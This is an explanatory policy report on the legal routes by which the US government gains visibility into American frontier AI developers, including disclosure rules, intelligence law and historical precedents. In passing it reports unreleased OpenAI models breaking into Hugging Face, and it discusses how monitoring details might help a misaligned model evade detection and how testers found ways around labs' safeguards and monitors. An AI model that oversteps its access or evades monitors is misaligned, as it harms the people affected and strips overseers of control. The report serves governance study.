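# Legal authorities for US government visibility into American frontier AI developers

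## What the government would need to know, and the legal routes to it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading American ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are private-sector companies, and no single federal law sets out what they must tell the government. Officials learn about unreleased models through a mix of older legal powers, presidential orders, contracts, state laws and promises. They want timely, checkable knowledge of a developer's models, training, security, internal use and incidents, which is usually called visibility.

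A developer can finish a model and have its own staff use it long before anyone outside the company hears of it. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, according to the model's system card (the technical report a developer publishes about a model), and announced the model on April 7, six weeks later. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Some officials knew about the model early. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that a Commerce Department testing office had begun work on Mythos before Anthropic acknowledged that the model existed, and the Miami Herald reported that the company briefed senior officials before the limited release. In both cases, the officials seem to have learned of the model from Anthropic itself.

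Six weeks of internal use before release is fairly short. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, put the usual period at months. Some models may now never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

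### The information at stake

Six kinds of information matter most:

- Training runs, planned or under way: how large they are, where they take place and when they will finish. The 2023 executive order on AI used a compute threshold, a number of training operations, to decide which runs companies had to report.
- The capabilities of unreleased models, above all in hacking, biology and AI research itself.
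- Internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company: for which tasks, with what access and with how much human supervision.
- The security of model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model.
- Test results, both the developer's own and those of outside evaluators.
- Incidents, in which a model caused or nearly caused serious harm or slipped out of control, as when unreleased OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

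Training is probably the easiest of these to notice from outside, because it takes so much hardware. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a finished copy can run on only a few.

Internal deployment is much harder to notice than a public release. Users complain about a product on the market, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors examine it, but Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model in internal use leaves no such traces. To compel disclosure, a regulator must first establish that the law covers the company or the model, but only the company has the facts needed to establish this (training compute, capabilities, actual use). Kwon and Casper find that each of the usual remedies solves only part of this problem. Incident reports arrive after the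 failure. Periodic summaries come earlier but omit the underlying data. A power to request code or weights allows close inspection, but only if the regulator already knows what to request and from whom.

Internal models also change without any release to mark the change. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, adding tools and connections. By March the system may be substantially different, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure.

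### What companies could disclose about internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers possible disclosures item by item. It treats a model as internally deployed if the model does privileged work in a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if outsiders can also use it. The paper sorts the disclosures into four categories, and the danger of disclosure differs between them.

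The government would first need to know about capabilities, including how a company's internal model relates to its public ones, how it scores on tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's computing for running models goes to internal systems. This information would let outsiders, including competitors, gauge how fast the company is moving, and a visible shift of computing power towards internal research could push rivals to speed up.

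Under usage, a company would report the tasks it gives its models, how long the models run without human steering (seconds or days), and the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews. These reports could reveal proprietary methods or embarrass the company, since admitting to little human review invites regulators' attention.

Safety mitigations, the monitoring and control measures around a model, are the most security-sensitive category. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help a thief and might help a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate training methods, which a company can describe fairly freely, from the workings of particular monitors, which it should share only through secure channels.

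Governance covers prohibited uses, access lists, channels for staff concerns and the schedule for revising them. It involves few technical secrets, but a company that must report unflattering findings may stop looking for them, or may cite a competitor's weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough.

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a general summary and share the sensitive detail in confidence with regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. If a company can report only a few items, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise the behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, the gap between internal and public capabilities, the mitigations in place, and the extent of human review in the training pipeline.

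They concede that such reports are hard to verify and that a company could understate its risks. They think the temptation to do so is weak, because a written record can later be used against its author. That offers little reassurance when the report is confidential, since a false statement comes to light only if something else exposes it.

### Five legal routes

In secret collection, intelligence agencies obtain information without the company's knowledge, for example by intercepting communications or recruiting a source. This doesn't require the company's cooperation and can reveal information it would rather hide. US law restricts secret collection when the target is a US person, a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and, with exceptions, companies incorporated in the United States.

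A standing duty to report requires every company in a defined class to send certain information on fixed dates or after a defined event, even if nobody suspects a problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, requires large developers to file quarterly summaries of the risks they find in internal use.

Compulsory process is a demand for information, such as a subpoena, that a court can enforce. It is directed at a particular company about a particular matter, and it can require internal documents and sworn testimony. The official who issues it must know enough to specify what is wanted, and the company can challenge it in court.

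The government can also require disclosure as a condition of something a company wants, such as a federal contract or an export licence. A company that does not want the contract or licence has no such obligation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, suggests a bargain of this type, in which companies would be transparent about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and help with security.

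Voluntary disclosure is whatever a company chooses to share, with or without a written agreement. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Access of this last kind can be extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR, a private evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and unpublished information about monitoring. But any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information, and each could redact that information. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgments.

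### Five tests for a legal power

The same five questions apply to each of these powers. The first is whether it binds all frontier developers or only those that sell to the government, operate in a certain state or have signed an agreement. The second is what officials get to see. A two-page summary and a working copy of the model both count as disclosure, but they support very different conclusions. The third is whether the information arrives before the training run, internal use or release in question, while officials can still prepare, or only afterwards.

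Officials also need to know whether the information is accurate. They may be able to run their own tests, inspect records or question staff under oath, or they may have to take the company's word. A penalty for false statements helps, but officials still have to detect them. Finally, how long the power lasts and who can end it depend heavily on its legal form.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
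|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, normally with the signature of the president or governor | The legislature, by a new statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional; for a state statute, also Congress, by preemption |
| Executive order | The president | The same president or any successor, by signature; Congress, by statute; a court, if the order is unlawful |
| Regulation | An agency, under a power that a statute gives it | The agency, usually through a new rulemaking with stated reasons; Congress; a court |
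| Agreement | The government and a company | Either side, on the terms of the agreement |

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. A statute may contain a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it.

An executive order directs federal officials. It can require a private company to report only if a statute already gives the president or an agency the power to demand the information. The reporting duty therefore fails if a later president withdraws the order, or if the statute lapses or turns out not to authorize the demand. Regulations take longer to make than executive orders and usually take longer to remove.

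### The agencies involved

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys companies. Several attempts to get information from AI developers have involved BIS because it has experience demanding data from companies.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. By October 2026 it had been renamed, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its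 research. The administration was also planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It plays a leading role in the voluntary testing programme the administration set up in 2026, and a top official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

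The Director of National Intelligence oversees and coordinates the work of the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director in late 2026, also leads the president's "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

### Arguments for and against visibility

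Supporters of visibility argue that if officials know what a model can do while it is still internal to its developer, they can use the time before release to patch software and warn hospitals or utilities. AI Frontiers calls this time an "adaptation buffer". Barnett goes further, arguing that a government that may one day want to slow AI development, or steer it towards safer methods, must be able to monitor training within its borders. He concedes that such monitoring is less useful to governments that accept less assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability.

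Theft is another concern. A foreign intelligence service that steals an internal model gets the newest technology months early, and the government knows more than any private company about how such services operate. AI Frontiers adds that the market will not supply the strongest protection because it would cost more than any single company could bear.

Other dangerous industries already accept inspection before anything reaches the public. Kwon and Casper cite the resident inspectors at nuclear plants and the trial protocols that drug companies submit in advance. Outside testers have also found weaknesses in AI developers' defenses. Charnock and colleagues describe a METR researcher who discovered several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring after attacking it for three weeks, and British and American government testers who found ways around the safeguards of both Anthropic and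 OpenAI.

Opponents can argue that every copy of a sensitive report is another that could be stolen, and that the government may fail to protect the copies it holds. AI Frontiers recounts that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Opponents can also object that reports would reveal trade secrets. A competitor could profit from knowing the date of a training run or how a company divides its computing power, and confidentiality rules protect this information only as long as people follow them.

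The cost is uncertain. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company must inventory its internal models. Some of the tests they recommend take a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. Kwon and Casper also warn that a rule could burden legitimate research if it draws the line between research and deployment in the wrong place.

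Officials could also misuse the information, and confidential reporting does not solve this problem because it leaves fewer people in a position to notice. Advance knowledge gives officials leverage even where they have no power to block a model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The stated reason was security, but officials could use the same leverage to favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Some critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's closer ties to the White House could lead it to alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

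The public has little way to tell whether any of this happens. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework for reviewing models that it agreed with companies in August 2026. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued over the secrecy, fearing it could conceal manipulation of AI models or hide corruption, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

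## Why US intelligence agencies do not monitor American AI companies

US law mostly bars intelligence agencies from secretly collecting information on American AI developers, although this method would depend least on the developers' goodwill. The same rules protect every other American citizen and business. They come from a presidential order, two statutes, and guidelines that each agency writes and the Attorney General approves.

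### Executive Order 12333

*Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2008, sets the basic rules. It defines US persons to include companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them, and unincorporated associations made up substantially of citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore US persons, and a minority stake held by a foreign state's investment fund would not change that. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a US person, although its American employees are.

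Under section 2.3, agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the head of the agency sets and the Attorney General approves. The section lists ten kinds of information that the procedures can cover. Six of them could matter for an AI company:

- public information, and information collected with the consent of the person concerned;
- foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, including when it concerns corporations;
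- information from a lawful foreign intelligence, counterintelligence, drug or terrorism investigation;
- information needed to protect the safety of people or organisations;
- images from satellites or aircraft, if the agency did not direct them at specific US persons;
- information obtained incidentally that may point to a breach of the law.

The order defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organisations or persons, or about international terrorists. Information about a model that an American company trains in Texas does not fit this definition. When foreign intelligence has to be collected inside the United States and cannot be obtained openly, the FBI normally collects it. Other agencies may do so if the intelligence is significant, but never to learn about the domestic activities of US persons.

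The order also limits how agencies collect intelligence. Inside the United States, they must use the least intrusive technique that will work, and the CIA may not carry out electronic surveillance except for training, testing and countermeasures. Anyone who joins an American organisation on behalf of an intelligence agency must normally tell the organisation's officials. The Attorney General can approve procedures for exceptions, but only where the participation is essential to a lawful purpose. Without such an exception, the NSA could not have one of its officers take a research job at OpenAI and secretly report back.

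### The Attorney General guidelines

Each agency applies the order through its own guidelines. Much depends on when an agency has "collected" information, a term the order does not define. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that the guidelines generally treat information as collected once a part of the agency receives it. Information that only passes through a system does not count, and neither does material that an analyst views without saving or using it. After collection, the agency must remove identifying details where it can, delete the information when it no longer needs it, and restrict who else sees it.

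In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence applied these rules to AI models for the first time. According to Feldman, its interim guidance does not count acquiring a commercial model as collecting the model's training data. An agency can therefore buy and study an American model without taking on legal duties for all the personal information in that data.

No court supervises the guidelines. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* criticises them because the executive branch both writes and enforces them, and they differ between agencies.

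### The statutes

Congress has added limits that a president cannot remove. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires a court order for most electronic surveillance and physical searches inside the United States for intelligence purposes. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. For an American target, this generally means someone who knowingly spies or prepares sabotage or terrorism for a foreign power. A company does not qualify merely by building a dangerous model for its own commercial reasons.

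Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the NSA target foreigners without individual court orders if it reasonably believes they are abroad. The FISA court approves the general procedures but has no part in choosing targets. Just Security puts the number of targets in 2025 at nearly 350,000. The NSA may not use section 702 to target an American anywhere or a foreigner inside the United States, or to target a foreigner abroad as a pretext for obtaining an American's communications.

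The CIA's limits date to the National Security Act of 1947, which created the agency without "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". That restriction still appears in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), so the CIA cannot order a company to hand over documents. The Rockefeller Commission, a presidential panel that examined the CIA's domestic activities in 1975, concluded in its *Legal Analysis* that everything the agency does must relate in some way to foreign intelligence.

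### The abuses behind the rules

Most of these restrictions date from the mid-1970s, when investigators established that the agencies had spied on Americans for decades. The best-known inquiry, the Senate's Church Committee, documented that the CIA had opened Americans' letters and kept files on opponents of the Vietnam War, that the FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King Jr., and that the NSA had for years received copies of international telegrams. The telegraph companies had supplied the telegrams voluntarily, so requiring their consent would not have protected their customers. In response, Congress passed FISA, and Presidents Ford and Carter issued the orders that Reagan's replaced. The Church Committee's records became eligible for release only in October 2026, subject to a declassification review, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany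 S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### An example: a model that can attack power grids

Suppose the NSA suspects that an American lab has trained a model able to attack power grids. The lab uses the model internally and has not announced it. The agency wants to know whether the suspicion is correct and how capable the model is.

An intelligence agency can ask an AI company for information and lawfully collect what the company agrees to provide. The NSA's part in the government's voluntary model tests relies on this consent. The company might even provide a working copy of its model, which would reveal more about the model's capabilities than any intercepted email. But the company decides whether to cooperate, which version officials see and when they see it. An employee's leak of the test results would probably not count as consent, because Executive Order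 12333 refers to the consent of the person whom the information concerns, in this case the company.

The agency can also read whatever the lab publishes and test its released models like any other customer. These sources provide at most hints about an unreleased model. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview revealed the model's internal use only after the fact.

If there is evidence that an engineer at the lab works for a foreign intelligence service, however, the FBI can open a counterintelligence investigation, and the FISA court can authorise surveillance of the engineer, even if he is an American citizen. If he sends the results of the grid tests to his handlers, investigators will see them. But the court's order covers the engineer, not his employer, and court-approved rules limit what investigators can keep about other Americans. Investigators would learn what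 interested the spy, which may not include the tests.

A criminal investigation would give the FBI stronger tools, including search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. But no general federal law makes it a crime to train a model that could attack a grid. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people for breaking into or damaging computers, not for having the ability to do so. The Attorney General's guidelines for the FBI's domestic work let agents make limited inquiries without evidence of a crime, but a full investigation requires a factual basis for suspecting a crime or a defined threat to national security. If the model had already broken into a utility's network, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the FBI would have that basis, but only after the attack.

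Finally, the NSA might come across the information by accident. For example, a hacker it monitors in Russia might tell another that he has seen the lab's test results. The NSA may use the message if it has foreign intelligence value. In its reports, it would normally replace the company's name with a label such as "USP1", and an official who wanted the name would have to request it and explain why. According to Just Security, the NSA can usually keep such material for up to five years, or longer if a senior official certifies that it serves an intelligence purpose. The NSA could not monitor the hackers in order to learn about the lab, and a hacker's claim is weak evidence of what a model can do.

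The order allows agencies to collect information needed to protect people's safety. A lawyer for the agency might invoke this category because a long blackout can kill people, but it only describes information that an agency may hold. It does not oblige the lab to answer questions, and the agency would still need a court order under FISA to intercept the lab's communications.

### American and Chinese labs

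If the lab were Chinese, the agencies would have many more options. A Chinese company in China is a foreign organisation, so they may collect foreign intelligence on its models. The CIA may try to recruit its engineers. The NSA may target their messages under section 702 when these pass through American service providers, or collect them abroad under Executive Order 12333, which requires neither court approval nor a specific target. Just Security describes a programme that recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and stored the recordings for 30 days.

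| Method | Chinese lab in China | American lab in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Read publications and test released models | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intercept the communications of staff | Allowed, without an individual court order | Only with a court order, on evidence of work for a foreign power or of a crime |
| Recruit an employee as a secret source | Allowed | Not for foreign intelligence aimed at the lab's domestic activities; the FBI may use sources in a lawful investigation |
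| Search computers secretly | Allowed, with approval inside the executive branch | Only with a court order |
| Test an unreleased model | Only if an agency can obtain a copy | With the company's consent |

In principle, the government could therefore learn about a dangerous model in Hangzhou sooner than about one in San Francisco. But legal permission to spy on a foreign lab does not guarantee success, because the lab may guard its secrets well. An American developer may also volunteer information, and a model provided for testing is usually better evidence than a stolen document.

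A company that employs foreign nationals is still protected by these rules. A Chinese researcher on a work visa in California is not a US person under the order, but section 702 cannot be used to target anyone inside the United States. Agencies also may not collect foreign intelligence for the purpose of learning about Americans' domestic activities, and that ban still protects the researcher's employer.

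### What the agencies can still see

US intelligence agencies do have some coverage of American labs. Foreign intelligence services want to steal from the labs, and an agency that watches a foreign service can learn which labs and models that service is targeting. The labs also have their own reasons to talk to the government about foreign attacks.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in its August 2026 report that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI firms about foreign spying. It directed the FBI's counterintelligence division and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the government's defences against foreign spies, to brief AI developers on threats and ask them for information in return. Developers would answer voluntarily, and the questions would cover foreign misuse of their models, break-ins, theft,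 sabotage and attempts to copy a model's abilities by querying it.

Every item on that list concerns foreigners. A lab could answer all the questions truthfully without mentioning that its newest model can attack power grids, unless a foreign service had tried to steal or use the model. Officials would at least learn from a report of an attempted theft that the model exists.

The bill that the report accompanies, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would widen these contacts in three ways. First, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI developers. Only developers that already serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department could take part. Any information they gave the government in return would be exempt from public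 disclosure. The bill states that the programme creates no new authority to collect intelligence on US persons.

Second, the same centre would provide a secure facility where outside researchers could test models before release, with the consent of the companies that own them. Third, five intelligence agencies would each select two employees a year to spend up to a year at organisations with experience in advanced technology. These fellows would work openly, under a written agreement with the host, and might learn a good deal about how a lab works. A company could decline to take part in any of the three provisions.

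### How durable the rules are

Section 702 expired in June 2026. Just Security attributes the lapse to some lawmakers' objections to an intelligence nomination and to a long dispute over whether the law needed reform. Collection continued because the court had already approved the programme's procedures. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the existing court orders run until March 17, 2027. It also reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to attach renewal to the annual defence bill.

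Section 702 never allowed the NSA to target American AI companies, so its lapse affects them only indirectly. If collection does stop in March, the agencies will lose some of the foreign messages that might reveal the theft of an American model or mention what the model can do.

A president could amend Executive Order 12333 to relax its ban on collecting foreign intelligence about Americans' domestic activities, and the Attorney General could approve new guidelines. Agencies could then perhaps collect more from willing employees or commercial data brokers. They would still need a court order under FISA to tap a lab's communications, and the limits on the CIA and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches would still apply.

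The Senate bill would write more of the limits into statute. It would state that the Director of National Intelligence, who also leads the president's AI task force, has no subpoena or police powers. It would also remove any authority the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office has to collect information targeting US persons, which expressly include American corporations under the bill. The office could still exchange information with private companies.

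The bill would also narrow the statutory definition of "national intelligence" to cover only foreign threats. The current definition covers any matter bearing on national or homeland security, which is broad enough to include a dangerous model built by an American company. The Senate committee reported the bill in May 2026, and the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026).

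## Earlier US oversight of dangerous knowledge developed in private hands

The US government has several times learned about dangerous private research without spying. Nuclear weapons information is secret by law from the moment it is created, patent applicants describe their inventions to officials, and laboratories and chemical plants that handle certain substances must register or report. The NSA wanted a similar legal power over cryptography but failed to get it and settled for voluntary review.

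### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over nuclear technology. It also created a legal category, restricted data, which covered information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, and using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided the information was safe to publish. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies under licence but kept the restricted data category.

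A document can be restricted data even if no official has marked it. A physicist who works out a nuclear bomb design alone at home, without ever seeing a government secret, has produced restricted data, so lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". According to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, officials once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen.

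Ordinary classification generally doesn't cover privately developed information. President Carter's 1978 order on classified information generally barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no government secrets, unless the government first acquired an interest in it. The current order, from 2009, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Officials therefore normally cannot classify an AI company's own training methods. If a model produced a workable nuclear bomb design, however, the design would presumably be restricted data.

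The 1954 act makes it a crime to pass on restricted data with reason to believe that this will harm the United States, and it lets the government ask a court to stop a disclosure. But it does not require the physicist to report the design. Physical material is easier to track, because a company needs a licence to hold enriched uranium or plutonium and must admit inspectors, while someone who only writes about bombs does not have to do either.

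In the best-known test of the law, the government learned of an article from the magazine that planned to publish it. In February 1979 Samuel Day, managing editor of the political magazine *The Progressive*, sent the Department of Energy a draft article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia account of the case, Day wanted the department to check the draft's technical accuracy. Officials concluded that it contained restricted data and offered to rewrite it without the sensitive parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court, although Morland had compiled the article from public sources.

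Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that under its own theory the government had to prove only that the information met the definition in the Atomic Energy Act and that the magazine had the required knowledge. It did not have to prove that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, blocked publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster.

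The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. The law gave officials strong powers over an article they knew about, but those powers were of little use once other people had worked out the same secret.

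### Inventions in patent applications

Inventors tell the government about their work to get patents. A patent application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, and an applicant whose description is inadequate can lose the patent. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, traces how Congress used these applications to find militarily useful inventions during the two world wars and, through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, in peacetime.

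A small group at the Patent Office screens each application against lists of sensitive technologies supplied by defence agencies. The current lists are secret, but a 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. If an application seems sensitive, the office shows it to the relevant agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order (Patent Office notice, Federal Register, 2026).

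The secrecy order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Anyone who wilfully violates it risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent application. The order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it each time it finds that the national interest requires it. In 1980 the House committee learned that an application filed in 1933 was still under a secrecy order.

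The screening is broad, but it stops few applications. Of the 107,409 applications that arrived in fiscal year 1979, the office referred 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. In 200 of those 243 cases, the application already carried classification markings when it arrived. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) likewise found that most orders cover inventions developed with government sponsorship.

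At the end of fiscal year 2025, 6,543 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. Private inventors without government backing received 18 new orders that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 25 such orders in 2023 and none in 2024, although the total number of new orders rose from 125 to 356. These figures cover only new orders, so they do not show how many of the orders still in force bind private inventors.

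An inventor can appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce, but often without knowing why the agency objected. Once the Patent Office finds that the invention would otherwise qualify for a patent, the inventor can claim damages from the agency that requested the order, and can sue if the agency offers too little. Yet the House committee counted only 29 claims to the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand orders, and the department had denied ten of them. Defence agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy.

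Inventors could lose business because of secrecy orders. David Pelton Moore had developed a rubber-based explosive, and his attorney told the committee that Moore filed for a patent in 1955 because of pending deals to produce it, including one with the United Mine Workers. Moore testified that a secrecy order in 1956 ended the union's interest. He never learned which agency had requested the order.

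The system gives officials a detailed technical description of an invention, usually before the public sees it, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. Bobby Inman, then the director of the NSA, complained in 1979 that the act did not reach inventions for which nobody had sought a patent, and could do little about those already published. The government's own cryptographers had avoided applying for patents on some of their most important inventions. Nestor argues that patent reforms in force since 2013 have weakened the act further by giving inventors more freedom to publish before they file.

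An AI developer can keep its training methods as trade secrets and sell access to the resulting model without filing a patent application. Even if it did file, the application would describe a method but would not reveal what a particular model could do or how the company was using it.

### The dispute over cryptography

In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish serious work on cryptography, a field the NSA had long had largely to itself. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or discover that it was already breaking theirs. But banks and other businesses increasingly sent valuable information electronically and needed good codes to protect it.

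In a July 1977 letter, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was planning a symposium on cryptography, that it and its speakers could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. The law treated some cryptographic technology as a munition, and foreigners could learn about it from a public talk or paper, so presenting or publishing it might count as an unlicensed export. Meyer gave only his home address but was later found to work for the NSA.

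The institute held the symposium anyway. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that some graduate students had their faculty advisers present their papers so that their universities would stand behind them legally. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. The following April, Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. It allowed him to discuss the device only with federal agents, and gave no reason, end date or method of appeal. The university protested, newspapers across the country reported the story, and the government withdrew the order in June.

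Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He set up a senior committee to review future requests for such orders. But he had personally approved another order that year, on a voice scrambler designed by a group of inventors in Seattle. His reviewers had disagreed, and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt. The government lifted that order in October.

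Inman also remarked that nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had simply published in an academic journal. The law therefore covered researchers who applied for patents but not those who only published, although foreign governments could learn as much from a journal.

Inman wanted a broader power, similar to the one over nuclear information. In a speech in January 1979, he proposed that any restriction on publishing cover only a narrow core of critical information. The government would have to prove its case, perhaps before a special court, and compensate anyone who lost money. The Encryption Compendium, a guide to books and papers on the subject, says the NSA's attempt at legislation failed because Congress and the Carter administration had different policy aims.

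The NSA also gained access to cryptography research through grant proposals, which the National Science Foundation began sending it for review in 1977. The foundation pays for much of the basic research at American universities. In August 1980 it told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not fund parts of his project that the NSA had offered to fund itself. Adleman told the journal *Science* that he would not accept the NSA's money, because he feared the agency might later classify his results. The foundation eventually approved his grant, on terms that let it review potentially classifiable results before publication.

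By then the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida. They had no security clearances for this work, so they worked on the assumption that some publications could endanger national security. They considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge for themselves whether it was needed.

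In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals, and the agency would promptly return them with any requests for changes or delay. An author who disagreed could ask for an opinion from a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to accept the result. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from its applications, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

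The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers under the new arrangement and found security problems in two, which it resolved with their authors. But Wallerstein reports that the NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal before the agency could object, and that it expected the danger to grow as businesses brought more researchers into the field.

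That growth probably explains much of why the review faded. The review depended on the goodwill of a small academic community, and it offered little to researchers abroad or to companies that wanted to sell encryption. Authors who stopped sending papers faced no penalty. The NSA and researchers continued to argue over export rules, which still had legal force. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes later conflicts over talks at open meetings and contact with foreign visitors.

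### Dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required almost every laboratory that possesses "select agents", dangerous germs and toxins on an official list, to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Laboratories must keep records, report thefts, losses and releases, and get approval before certain high-risk experiments.

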